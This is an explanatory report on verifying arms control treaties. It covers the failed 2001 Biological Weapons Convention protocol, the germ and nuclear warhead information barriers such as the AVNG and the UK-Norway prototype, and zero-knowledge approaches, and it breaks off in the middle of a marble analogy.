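The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons and toxins. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could block an investigation. Members later agreed to submit yearly reports on matters such as their biodefence laboratories, but many governments did not submit them, and nobody checked the ones that were submitted.

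In 1994 the members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement to strengthen the convention. After six years of talks, the working text had grown to 343 pages, much of it in brackets because governments disagreed about the wording. In late March 2001, as Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued his own 218-page compromise.

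Under Tóth's draft, members would have declared certain facilities, including those for biodefence and for work with listed germs. A new international organisation would have sent inspectors on "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other members could have asked for clarification. A member that suspected a violation of the convention could have requested an investigation, either at a facility or in an area where an unusual disease had broken out. Hosts could have protected information unrelated to the convention, much as they can in a chemical weapons inspection.

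### The American objections

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that no amendment could fix it. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a "double rejection" because the United States had refused both the text and any further effort to negotiate such an agreement. Mahley made several arguments, only some of them about secrets (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

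Mahley argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheaters. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the convention, and that the list changed constantly. Governments could declare only some of them, and inspectors could visit only some of those.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 laboratories and plants that could be converted to make germ weapons, that 200 of them meet the criteria for declaration, and that inspectors visit ten of the 200 each year. A facility picked at random from the 10,000 then has a one in a thousand chance of a visit that year. A government that wants to cheat can avoid these visits by putting its programme in one of the 9,800 undeclared facilities. Mahley added that most visits would be in countries with large biological industries, which he thought were the least likely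 to be making weapons.

But the draft would also have let a government with evidence about an undeclared site ask for an investigation there. Random visits might have deterred cheating at the large, well-equipped plants that governments would have had to declare, pushing a secret programme into less suitable places.

Mahley argued that more access would not have helped. American officials had examined the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that enough access makes cheating almost certain to be detected. Mahley denied this for biology. If he was right, the protocol had a more basic problem than espionage, and even a perfect information barrier could not have saved it.

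His second argument concerned company secrets, which he said could look innocent in biotechnology. A competitor would know from the size of a plant's tanks how large a market the company expected, and might learn from the arrangement of ordinary equipment why it produced more cheaply than others. A company would have to cover up a great deal and still could not be sure what an inspector had worked out from the rest. Covering up would also attract suspicion, which a rival company or an unfriendly government could exploit by making false allegations. The company could then clear its name only by revealing what it had wanted to hide, whereas a chemical company can use a mass balance to settle doubts.

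The third argument was about biodefence, the work of protecting soldiers and civilians against germ weapons. The United States had the most extensive programme of any country in the talks, and therefore the most to lose. Mahley argued that if the rules exempted some biodefence work from declaration, a cheater could hide a weapons programme under the same exemption. If the rules covered all of it, he said, the risk to sensitive national security information would be "truly unbearable". Full declarations would presumably have exposed where American defences were weak, though he did not say so.

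The last main argument had little to do with secrets. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to end the export controls that richer countries coordinate, notably through the Australia Group, whose members restrict sales of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. The United States refused to weaken those controls. Mahley also said that parts of the draft would stop the Senate from ratifying it, but did not say which parts.

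He presented this as a balance of risk and benefit. He considered the risk to secrets unacceptable because he saw no gain in security to justify it, so a smaller risk or a more useful inspection might in principle have changed his answer.

### What happened when inspectors visited

By 2001 American drug companies had some experience of foreign inspectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed a large secret weapons programme, run partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. David Kelly, a British biological weapons expert, describes the visits that followed in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group.

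A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsova, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

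Moscow wanted visits in return. Kelly thinks this helped Soviet officials persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in, and that it also let Moscow make counter-accusations. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States formalized the arrangement in a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Procedures agreed the following May introduced managed access and limited sampling and recording.

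In 1993 and 1994 the British and Americans visited four Russian sites under these rules. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia defined each site by its legal owner, so the team could look next door only by giving up a visit somewhere else. The visitors still found signs of past weapons work at three of the sites, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for weapon-filling lines, though Kelly says they never found a "smoking gun". Russia did not open any of its military biological sites, and the process faded out after 1995.

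These visits count partly against Mahley's claim that inspection in biology yields nothing useful. Experts who walked through a building could tell that it was far too strong, or its containment too elaborate, for the work supposedly done there. But the visits were not random, because Pasechnik and a second defector, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, had helped the experts choose the sites and recognise lies. Without that help, the salt grinders might have seemed less odd. The visits also show why inspectors distrust managed access. The Russian hosts used rules meant for legitimate secrets to protect illegal ones, and Kelly concluded that limited access works only when the host cooperates a great deal.

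In early 1994 Russian inspectors visited two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut. Pfizer was worried about its commercial information and had agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The Indiana plant contained the long-derelict remains of an American germ weapons factory from the Second World War. Kelly thought that neither visit was likely to harm the company's business, but wrote that they sent "shock waves" through the industry. He believed that the hostility of Pfizer, and later of its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, contributed to the American rejection of the protocol.

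The Russians' visit to a British company that March went more smoothly. They suspected Evans Medical, in Liverpool, of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Its managers, accompanied by advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, gave the visitors the access they asked for and, at least by Kelly's account, satisfied them without much trouble.

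Britain and several other governments also held practice visits at their own laboratories and vaccine plants while the Ad Hoc Group was negotiating. They generally reported that a company could protect its secrets and still answer the visitors' questions. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because most of the governments that ran the trials wanted a protocol, and a friendly visitor may not try hard to learn what a competitor would want to know. Neither the trials nor the visits to Pfizer seem to have exposed a valuable secret, but a company often could not tell if they had.

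The drug industry was reacting to a risk that nobody had shown to be large. Still, it had reason to be cautious, because a drug company may depend for years on one or two products, and the protocol offered companies no commercial benefit in return for admitting inspectors.

### Allies, critics and a secret germ factory

Few governments in Geneva agreed with Washington. In the two days before Mahley spoke, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. These states included the members of the European Union, some of which had large drug companies of their own. Graham Pearson, who had headed Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, knew what a defence laboratory had to hide and still thought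 the protocol worth having.

*The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001) records that two weeks before the United States rejected the draft protocol, the former US ambassador James Leonard told a congressional subcommittee that it was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the country safer. Mahley feared that inspections would encourage false accusations, but Rissanen argued in her chapter of the VERTIC yearbook that a working system for checking accusations would leave less room for careless claims. Companies might reasonably prefer Mahley's view, since an accusation can hurt sales well before anyone disproves it.

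The near-unanimity in Geneva may also have been a little misleading. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks, reported that some diplomats suspected other delegations of praising the draft to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to block it. Serious disagreements remained. One delegation wanted to delete the references to companies' confidential information, which it called the concern of "only a few advanced countries". Others were still demanding an end to export controls. The talks could well have stalled over these demands even if the United States had stayed in them.

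On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times disclosed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects close to the limits of the convention. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily terrorists might do the same. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all of this was defensive and legal. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left the work out of its yearly reports to the other members.

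The disclosure supports Mahley on one point, since the United States evidently did have biodefence secrets it wanted to keep. But inspectors would have had good reason to ask about them. The convention bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, so whether a copied bomblet breaks that rule depends on why someone built it. American officials would have been furious to find one in Russia. In principle, a good procedure could have protected the secrets at a Pfizer plant, because they had nothing to do with the treaty, but inspectors could not have judged the bomblet without learning that it existed.

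It is hard to say how much secrecy influenced the decision. The administration had many other objections, and officials who believed the detection argument would probably have rejected the draft on that ground alone. But secrecy made the draft harder to accept and gave a powerful industry a reason to oppose it, which left few people in Washington with a strong interest in defending it.

### Why biology is harder to shield than chemistry

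Mahley argued that negotiators should not have modelled the protocol on the chemical treaty. The ingredients of nerve gas are often toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need special equipment that an inspector can recognise, and for economic reasons there are fairly few such plants. But almost any laboratory or plant that does biological work on a reasonable scale could be diverted to weapons, because a fermenter, the heated and stirred tank in which microbes multiply, can grow either a vaccine strain or a weapon.

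Peaceful and military research in biology are also hard to tell apart, because both need some of the same data. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) called the two kinds of research on disease "virtually indistinguishable" and pointed out that doctors, like weapons developers, need to know how virulent a germ is, how many cells cause an infection and how it behaves in the air.

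A second difficulty is that microbes multiply, so inspectors cannot rely on the mass balance that works at a chemical plant. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes becomes about a billion bacteria in ten hours if it has enough food. A cheater can therefore destroy a stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a pocket-sized vial. The amount of a dangerous germ that inspectors find, even if it is none, is weak evidence of how much the site held last month or will hold next month.

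Biological samples can also reveal more than chemical ones. A sample from a chemical plant can reveal a recipe, but a competitor would still have to build the process. A drug company may spend years breeding a strain of microbe that produces an unusually large amount of an antibiotic. If an inspector takes a few drops of liquid from the fermenter, they may contain living cells of that strain, and a competitor who obtained them could grow more. Killing the cells first would not solve the problem, because their DNA would still show how the company had altered them.

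### A yes or no for germs

In *Exploring the Possible Use of Information Barriers*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, examined whether a machine could detect a weapons germ in a sample without revealing anything else. The study borrowed an approach from warhead research, in which the two sides agree on a property, called an attribute, and the equipment reports only whether the object has it. It proposed treating each known weapons germ as an attribute, and judged that a short list of germs would cover the known range.

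The study suggested using the laboratory's own Microbial Detection Array for the measurement. The array is a slide carrying many short strands of DNA, each matching a stretch of a known microbe's genes. Technicians extract the DNA from a sample, label it with a dye and wash it over the slide. Fragments that match a strand stick to it and glow, and a computer uses the pattern of bright spots to identify the microbes in the sample.

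An inspector could learn a lot about a company's own organisms from the full pattern. A barrier would keep the pattern inside the machine and release only a line such as "anthrax bacterium: present" or "absent" for each germ on the list. This resembles the software that restricts chemical inspectors to listed compounds. An array also collects less information than a full reading of the DNA would, because a gene with no matching strand on the slide leaves no bright spot.

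Livermore did not build such a barrier. The study concluded only that one could be added once governments had decided what the inspections were for. It also proposed a method, called Information Loss Analysis, for quantifying how much information a given measurement might leak. This would be useful because even a simple positive result can disclose confidential information. For example, if a company has told nobody that it is developing a plague vaccine, a positive test for plague would reveal the project.

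A more serious limitation comes from the convention itself, which lets members hold dangerous germs in types and quantities suited to peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker may legally keep anthrax, so finding it there would not show a violation. In a warhead inspection, a yes from the information barrier can confirm what the host declared, but inspectors at a vaccine plant would still need to know how much anthrax there was and why. To find out, they would have to see records, equipment and people, which the barrier does not protect.

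It would be most useful where a government had declared that a site held none of the listed germs, because a single positive result would contradict the declaration. Even there, it might miss a newly designed organism, and the institutes that Kelly's colleagues visited had been working on novel agents as well as familiar ones.

### The talks since 2022

The 2001 rejection ended serious negotiation on verification for two decades. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, and its agenda includes compliance, verification and possible legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. An October 2025 version of its *Draft final report of the Working Group* encouraged voluntary transparency measures but conceded that these could not replace verification.

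When the December 2025 session closed, delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft, according to Richard Guthrie, who attends the meetings and reports on them (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5%, he reported in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). That figure includes passages accepted only in informal talks, and almost all of the disputed list of what future discussions on verification might cover. The members have therefore nearly agreed on what to discuss, but they are still far from allowing laboratory inspections.

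Even the agreed passages bind no government until all of them accept the whole text, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process "risks imploding".

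The group's last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. Any report the group adopts will go to a conference of all the members in 2027, which would decide how to act on it.

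## How does an information barrier confirm a warhead without showing its design?

Livermore's idea of a yes-or-no machine for germs came from nuclear arms control, where laboratories had been working on information barriers since the 1980s. Treaties had not dealt with the problem of confirming a warhead without revealing its design. New START counted warheads through the missiles and bombers that carried them, as Göttsche and Kirchner explain in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (2014). Inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

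A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would have to cover those in storage. Before a sealed container went to a dismantlement site, inspectors would then want to know that it held a real warhead. Otherwise the host could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons.

### Why the readings are secret

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that can pass through the wall of a container. The metal is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of the same element with different atomic weights. Bomb makers want plutonium-239 and try to limit plutonium-240. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, which a good detector records as peaks on a graph. The heights of the peaks show the proportions of the isotopes. Other peaks can reveal lead shielding around the plutonium.

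Neutrons help to show how much plutonium an object contains. They come largely from plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From these three rates, an analyst can calculate the rate of spontaneous splitting, the number of extra neutrons produced by chain reactions in the metal, and the share of neutrons that come from other reactions. The rate of spontaneous splitting gives the mass of plutonium-240. If that mass is 231 grams, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6% of the metal, the object contains about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium.

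A rival weapons laboratory would want all of this information, including the chain-reaction figure, which is also a clue to the shape and density of the metal. In the late 1990s American, Russian and international experts reviewed every method they could think of, starting with those that the IAEA already used at civilian plants. They found that every method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. MacArthur writes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object produces a classified result.

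The United States also could not legally show such readings to a Norwegian or IAEA inspector, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

### Attributes and templates

Designers have proposed two main ways to turn a secret reading into a yes or a no. The attribute method, which Livermore borrowed, tests the object for set properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. In the template method, the two sides measure a reference warhead, store the readings inside the barrier, and compare every later item with them.

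A template is hard to imitate because a dummy would have to match the whole pattern. In *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester add that a template may need a shorter measurement. But they ask how the inspector can trust the first item. If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, every later dummy will match it. Letting the inspector choose a deployed missile as the source of the reference would make this deception harder, since a country is unlikely to keep dummies on its missiles. The template is probably secret too, so it has to be stored between inspections where the inspector can't read it and the host can't change it.

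Attribute tests need no reference warhead, and the same set of attributes can serve for several types of warhead. But anything with the agreed properties passes. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would satisfy a test for mass and isotopes, and a country with tonnes of surplus plutonium could make many such lumps. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a threshold far below the true value proves little, but one close to the true value reveals more of the secret. The choice of attribute can also reveal information. If the parties agree to test whether the plutonium is symmetrical, the inspector learns that the host's warheads are symmetrical. Nicholas and colleagues therefore say that the reason for choosing an attribute must be unclassified as well.

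Gamma-ray measurements also have physical limits. Plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays, and 2.4 millimetres of it stops half of those at 600 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy). The detector therefore measures only the plutonium near the surface, and a thick enough outer layer of weapons-grade metal could hide lower-grade material beneath it. Uranium is even harder to measure because just a little shielding interferes with its gamma rays.

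In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the IAEA monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. The project chose to check attributes. Its working group considered confirming that an item had the properties of a warhead or warhead part, or following warheads from the moment they left their missiles, but thought both options posed too great a security risk. It settled for accepting plutonium in secret shapes without trying to show that the pieces came from weapons. The project's information barrier, the best known of its kind, was therefore never meant to confirm a warhead, and its lights could show only that a container held a good deal of weapons-grade plutonium.

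### One measurement in the AVNG

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the three attributes the Initiative agreed on. Plutonium must be present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and the mass must be above a threshold, which the parties would probably set separately for each stock of plutonium. The experts then wrote a specification for a machine called the AVNG. The Initiative ended in 2002, but the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov later built an AVNG under a contract with its American counterparts and demonstrated it in June 2009 with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms.

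*The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes the finished machine. The detectors and computers stand in a metal-shielded room that keeps radio signals in. At the start of the day, the operators run a calibration with known radioactive sources and then a background measurement with an empty container. The control computer prevents them from skipping either step.

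The operators then load a sealed container, and a hydraulic system moves it into a cavity about half a metre wide. The cavity is surrounded by 164 tubes of helium-3, a gas used to detect neutrons. A germanium detector records the gamma rays. Suppose the container holds 3.5 kilograms of plutonium with an isotope ratio of 0.07, like one of the test sources at Sarov.

The measurement computer first looks for plutonium's characteristic gamma-ray peaks, then calculates the isotope ratio from a narrow band near 640 keV. Both isotopes have peaks there, so close in energy that the container wall weakens them almost equally and hardly changes the measured ratio. The computer combines the ratio with the neutron counts to calculate the mass. It compares each of the three secret results with its threshold and sends the answers by optical fibre to a panel outside the room, which has a red and a green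 lamp for each attribute. For this container, all three green lamps light up. A 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 should produce one green light, for the presence of plutonium, and two red ones.

The 2001 specification aimed to leave no secret data in the equipment for anyone to steal. It called for storing programs in memory that cannot be rewritten and readings in memory that is erased when the power goes off, with no hard disks. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power. MacArthur says the best protection is never to collect the data, an idea that some later methods take much further.

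The inspectors also need to check the machine, so the AVNG has an open mode, in which a monitor shows the full readings for unclassified plutonium. Containers of this material have grooves cut in their sides, and the machine will not enter open mode without them. A dishonest builder might program the machine to give correct answers in open mode and false ones when the readings are hidden. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the design guards against this. One computer controls the modes and another takes the measurements. Data can pass only from the measuring computer to the other, so the measuring program gets no signal about which mode the machine is in. This is a good precaution, but a rigged program might still recognise the unclassified plutonium from its readings.

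### Why the thresholds must be fixed in advance

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal almost everything the barrier is meant to hide if the inspector may choose the questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector knows only that a warhead contains between 0 and 8 kilograms of plutonium. She sets the threshold at 4 kilograms and gets a green light, so the mass is between 4 and 8. She tries 6 and gets a red light, so it is between 4 and 6. Testing at 5 would halve the range again.

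After *n* answers, the mass lies within a range of

*R* / 2ⁿ

where *R* is the original range. Ten answers divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The inspector now knows the mass to within 8 grams, about one part in a thousand of the range she started with, although she has never seen a reading. Errors in the detectors would blur this result, but she could reduce the blur by repeating each measurement.

If the threshold stays at 2 kilograms, the inspector learns almost nothing new by measuring the same warhead again. An exception is a warhead very close to the threshold, because random errors will turn the light sometimes red and sometimes green, and the proportion shows how close it is. The host also has to watch for different thresholds at different sites. If the same kind of part passes at 2 kilograms at one site and fails at 3 at another, the inspector knows that its mass is between 2 and 3 kilograms.

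Even a single fixed threshold reveals something, since a host that accepts a threshold of 2 kilograms admits that its items normally contain more. An American demonstration in 2000 used a threshold of 500 grams, which revealed nothing new because the United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least that much.

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, propose a way to measure these leaks. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is what the inspector sees, a perfect barrier would satisfy

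*p*(*X* | *Y*) = *p*(*X*)

meaning that the answer does not change the inspector's beliefs about the secret at all. That is possible only if the answer has nothing to do with the secret. Since a warhead's mass is both the secret and the thing the inspector is asking about, some leakage is unavoidable, and Reinhardt and colleagues count it in bits. One bit is the answer to an even yes-or-no question.

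Researchers tested an information barrier on an imaginary treaty item made of caesium and either cobalt or yttrium. The host wanted to hide which of the two it contained, which is one bit of information. The barrier counted gamma rays in one energy band and reported "valid" if the count fell within an agreed range. For an inspector with the most damaging prior suspicions, a wide range leaked nearly 0.8 of that bit. A narrow range leaked very little, but by the researchers' figures it would also reject a genuine item more than a third of the time unless the measurement ran for longer.

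### Who can trust the box?

The host needs assurance that the equipment cannot leak the host's secrets, which is called certification, and the inspector needs assurance that it reports the truth, which is called authentication. An inspector who built the box might hide a transmitter in it, or make the delay before the light comes on encode the mass. A host who built it might rig the green light to come on for a dummy.

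*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) argues that either concern is fairly easy to satisfy separately. But both parties want to be the last to examine the box in private, and only one can be. The box also has to stay in the host's building, next to the host's warheads, so in practice the host has the advantage. MacArthur and colleagues think this matters less because a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when its turn comes to inspect, and because either side can refuse a design it distrusts.

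Inspectors could test an information barrier by measuring something whose contents they already know. At a civilian plant, they can take reference samples from the stock they are checking, but Langner and colleagues point out that examining a reference taken from a stock of warheads would reveal what the barrier is meant to hide. For warheads, inspectors therefore have to use unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the real thing. Nicholas and colleagues ask, "Why should the monitors believe the red/green lights?" and list several partial remedies.

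One remedy is to let the inspector choose the equipment at random. The host examines several identical units and certifies them all. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes another home to disassemble, and the two sides seal the rest as spares. Because the host cannot predict the choice, it cannot rig any unit without risking discovery.

Suppose the inspector randomly picks one of ten units to use and another to take home, where her experts can recognise any tampering. The host's best plan is to rig five. The chance that she uses a rigged unit is one in two, and the chance that she then takes home a clean one is five in nine, so the plan works about 28% of the time. If she takes three home, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance falls to about 13%. Those are poor odds for a government that would be disgraced if caught. But the calculation assumes that nobody alters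 the chosen unit between its selection and its use, while it is in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody fully understands how it would work in practice.

Another remedy is to design the equipment together, so that neither side has to accept a component it does not understand. Britain and Norway have been trying this since 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not share weapon data with Norway, so the team began with radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium to avoid proliferation problems, according to the UK government.

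The result is a cheap, battery-powered unit made from standard electronic parts. It checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed value. Because the unit is designed jointly, the inspector knows thoroughly how it should work. But she cannot tell from this whether the unit in front of her still matches the drawings, so she would probably need random selection as well.

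*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer proposal from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, that divides the box between the host and the inspector. Sandia's earlier barriers already separated a "red" side, which handles the secret reading, from a "black" side, which shows the answer. In the new design, the host builds the red hardware, the inspector writes the program that runs on it, and each supplies its own black side.

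The host then has no foreign circuits next to its warhead, and the inspector knows what calculation the machine should perform. The host still has to read the inspector's program to make sure it doesn't leak the mass through the permitted answer, and the inspector has to make sure that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully and receives a genuine signal from the detector. Brotz and colleagues give sensible reasons for the design, but they don't report a trial between governments.

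The last remedy is to use parts simple enough for both sides to understand completely. The final step only compares a number with a threshold, but a general-purpose computer can do far more, and any of its extra functions could hide a way to cheat. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that one American system made this comparison with a single 8-bit microcontroller instead of the 386-based computer used in earlier designs.

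The 386 has about 275,000 transistors. Some 8-bit processors of the 1970s have only a few thousand, few enough to check under a microscope, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions. A chip made decades ago is also easier to trust because nobody at the factory could have been planning to cheat in a future warhead inspection. But an old processor is slow, and inspectors would still have to check the rest of the machine. In the system that White describes, the detectors still fed a computer running Windows.

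### What the trials showed

| Trial | What the equipment measured | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral demonstration, Los Alamos, 1999 | Unclassified plutonium | Three attributes | Certification and authentication |
| Fissile Material Transparency demonstration, Los Alamos, 2000 | Unclassified plutonium and a US weapon component | Six attributes in about an hour | Authentication by Russia |
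| Next Generation system, United States, 2005–2008 | A wide range of plutonium sources | Commercial parts made it easier to build | The same parts made it harder to authenticate |
| AVNG, Sarov, 2009 | Unclassified plutonium, up to 3.5 kg | Correct lights in every test | Direct access for US observers |
| UK-Norway barrier, Dounreay, 2012, and later tests in 2014 | Plutonium samples of known composition | Isotope ratio only | Use on an unknown object |

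The demonstration in 2000 came closest to a real inspection. The Americans put a component of a nuclear weapon into the machine while a Russian delegation watched the lights. Besides the three Trilateral attributes, the machine checked how long ago chemists had purified the plutonium, whether it was metal rather than oxide, and whether it was roughly symmetrical. Nicholas and colleagues called it the only measurement of its kind ever made. American security officials had certified the machine, which shows that a nuclear power can accept the use of such a device on a classified object. The Russians could see that the lights gave the correct result for unclassified plutonium, but they had to trust the Americans about what was in the component.

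At Sarov the hosts kept the US observers even further away, in a conference room in an unrestricted part of the site. The observers spoke to the operators by telephone and watched videos of the measurements each afternoon. To show that the videos were genuine, the operators smiled and waved at the camera on request, and filmed objects that the Americans had handed over that morning, such as an airline baggage tag.

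In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report that the lights were correct for every container and that the machine shut down when the operators opened a door or cut the power. To imitate a secret item, they filled in a groove on one container and disconnected the monitor. Their account of the three days describes measurements of only three of the four plutonium sources made for the demonstration. The fourth would have been the hardest test, because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the two thresholds.

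Langner and colleagues say the first two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see diagnostic information. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the cause. One suggestion was to let only the host read error codes, over a one-way link that would assure the inspector that the host was not changing anything.

NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes a mock dismantlement in Norway in June 2009, where the British and Norwegians tried their prototypes. They swapped roles to reduce the risk of spreading weapon knowledge. Norway played "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained cobalt-60. Torland's staff took it apart in stages over several days, and at agreed points the inspectors checked the sealed container with the barrier. They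 relied on seals, cameras and room searches to make sure nobody swapped the container between checks.

A real inspection would probably use a barrier this way, because a green light proves little unless the inspector also knows where the container came from. But Torland supplied the equipment, and the exercise did not include authenticating it.

A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010, showed how easily secrecy about the building can undermine the measurement. The hosts refused to explain how the containers were built and provided no plans of the facility. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool the detector, so they never worked out a suitable inspection plan. In 2012 the team tested its barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland and then modified it to improve its accuracy. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) says that the barrier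 can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, but leaves open how inspectors should interpret the light when they measure an unknown object in the field.

### Why no treaty has used one

The Trilateral Initiative had a working concept and a draft legal framework. In 2002 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said its technical solutions could let the agency verify any form of the material without disclosing secrets. The United States and Russia ended the initiative that year. Cliff and colleagues give mainly political reasons: new governments in both countries had other priorities, a separate 2000 agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away, and Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate.

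The United States planned to submit whole weapon cores for inspection, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into 2-kilogram balls first. Melting the cores would have left Russia with less to hide than the United States, and so with less need for the barrier.

The working group also never settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the agency built it, the two governments might need up to 18 months to review it. The group preferred that the governments build several copies and let the agency take one away to examine.

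It also left open what would happen after a red light. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if ten of a store's 1,000 containers have been replaced with fakes. They would have to measure about 260. If the machine wrongly rejects one genuine item in a hundred, an honest host should expect two or three red lights. Opening those containers would expose the secret, and ignoring the lights would make the inspection pointless. The inspectors could measure those containers again, but that would not help if the cause was permanent, such as an unusual amount of shielding.

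By about 2011 Nicholas and colleagues considered the measurement problem solved and thought a toolkit existed for protecting the host's secrets. They called authentication the current primary effort. Barriers might well have improved faster if governments had needed them, but a treaty that counts missiles and bombers doesn't require a machine that recognises plutonium in a sealed container. A START III treaty might have created the need, and the US Energy Department studied ways of monitoring dismantlement for it in 1996 and 1997. But the United States and Russia never concluded that treaty, and with New START gone, no treaty limits even their missiles.

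## Can a warhead be confirmed without measuring anything secret?

An information barrier takes a secret reading and then hides it, so both sides have to trust the equipment that hides it. In 2012 Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research and Robert Goldston of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) proposed never taking the secret reading. They wanted an instrument that the inspector could read in full, because a genuine warhead would leave nothing secret on it. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

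### Marbles and square roots

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s for use with digital data, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015). A workshop paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains the principle with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, without telling him the number. Out of his sight, she puts in each of two buckets just enough marbles to bring a cup's total up to 100. If the cups hold 30 each, the buckets get 70 each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts. He finds 100 marbles in each bucket whatever number the cups held, so he learns nothing about that number.

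Suppose Alice is lying and the cups hold 30 and 40. She can fill the buckets with 70 and 60, but Bob has an even chance of pairing each cup with the wrong bucket and counting 90 and 110. If they play five rounds, her chance of escaping detection in all of them is one in 32, or about 3%. If she is caught, Bob also learns that the cups differ by 10.

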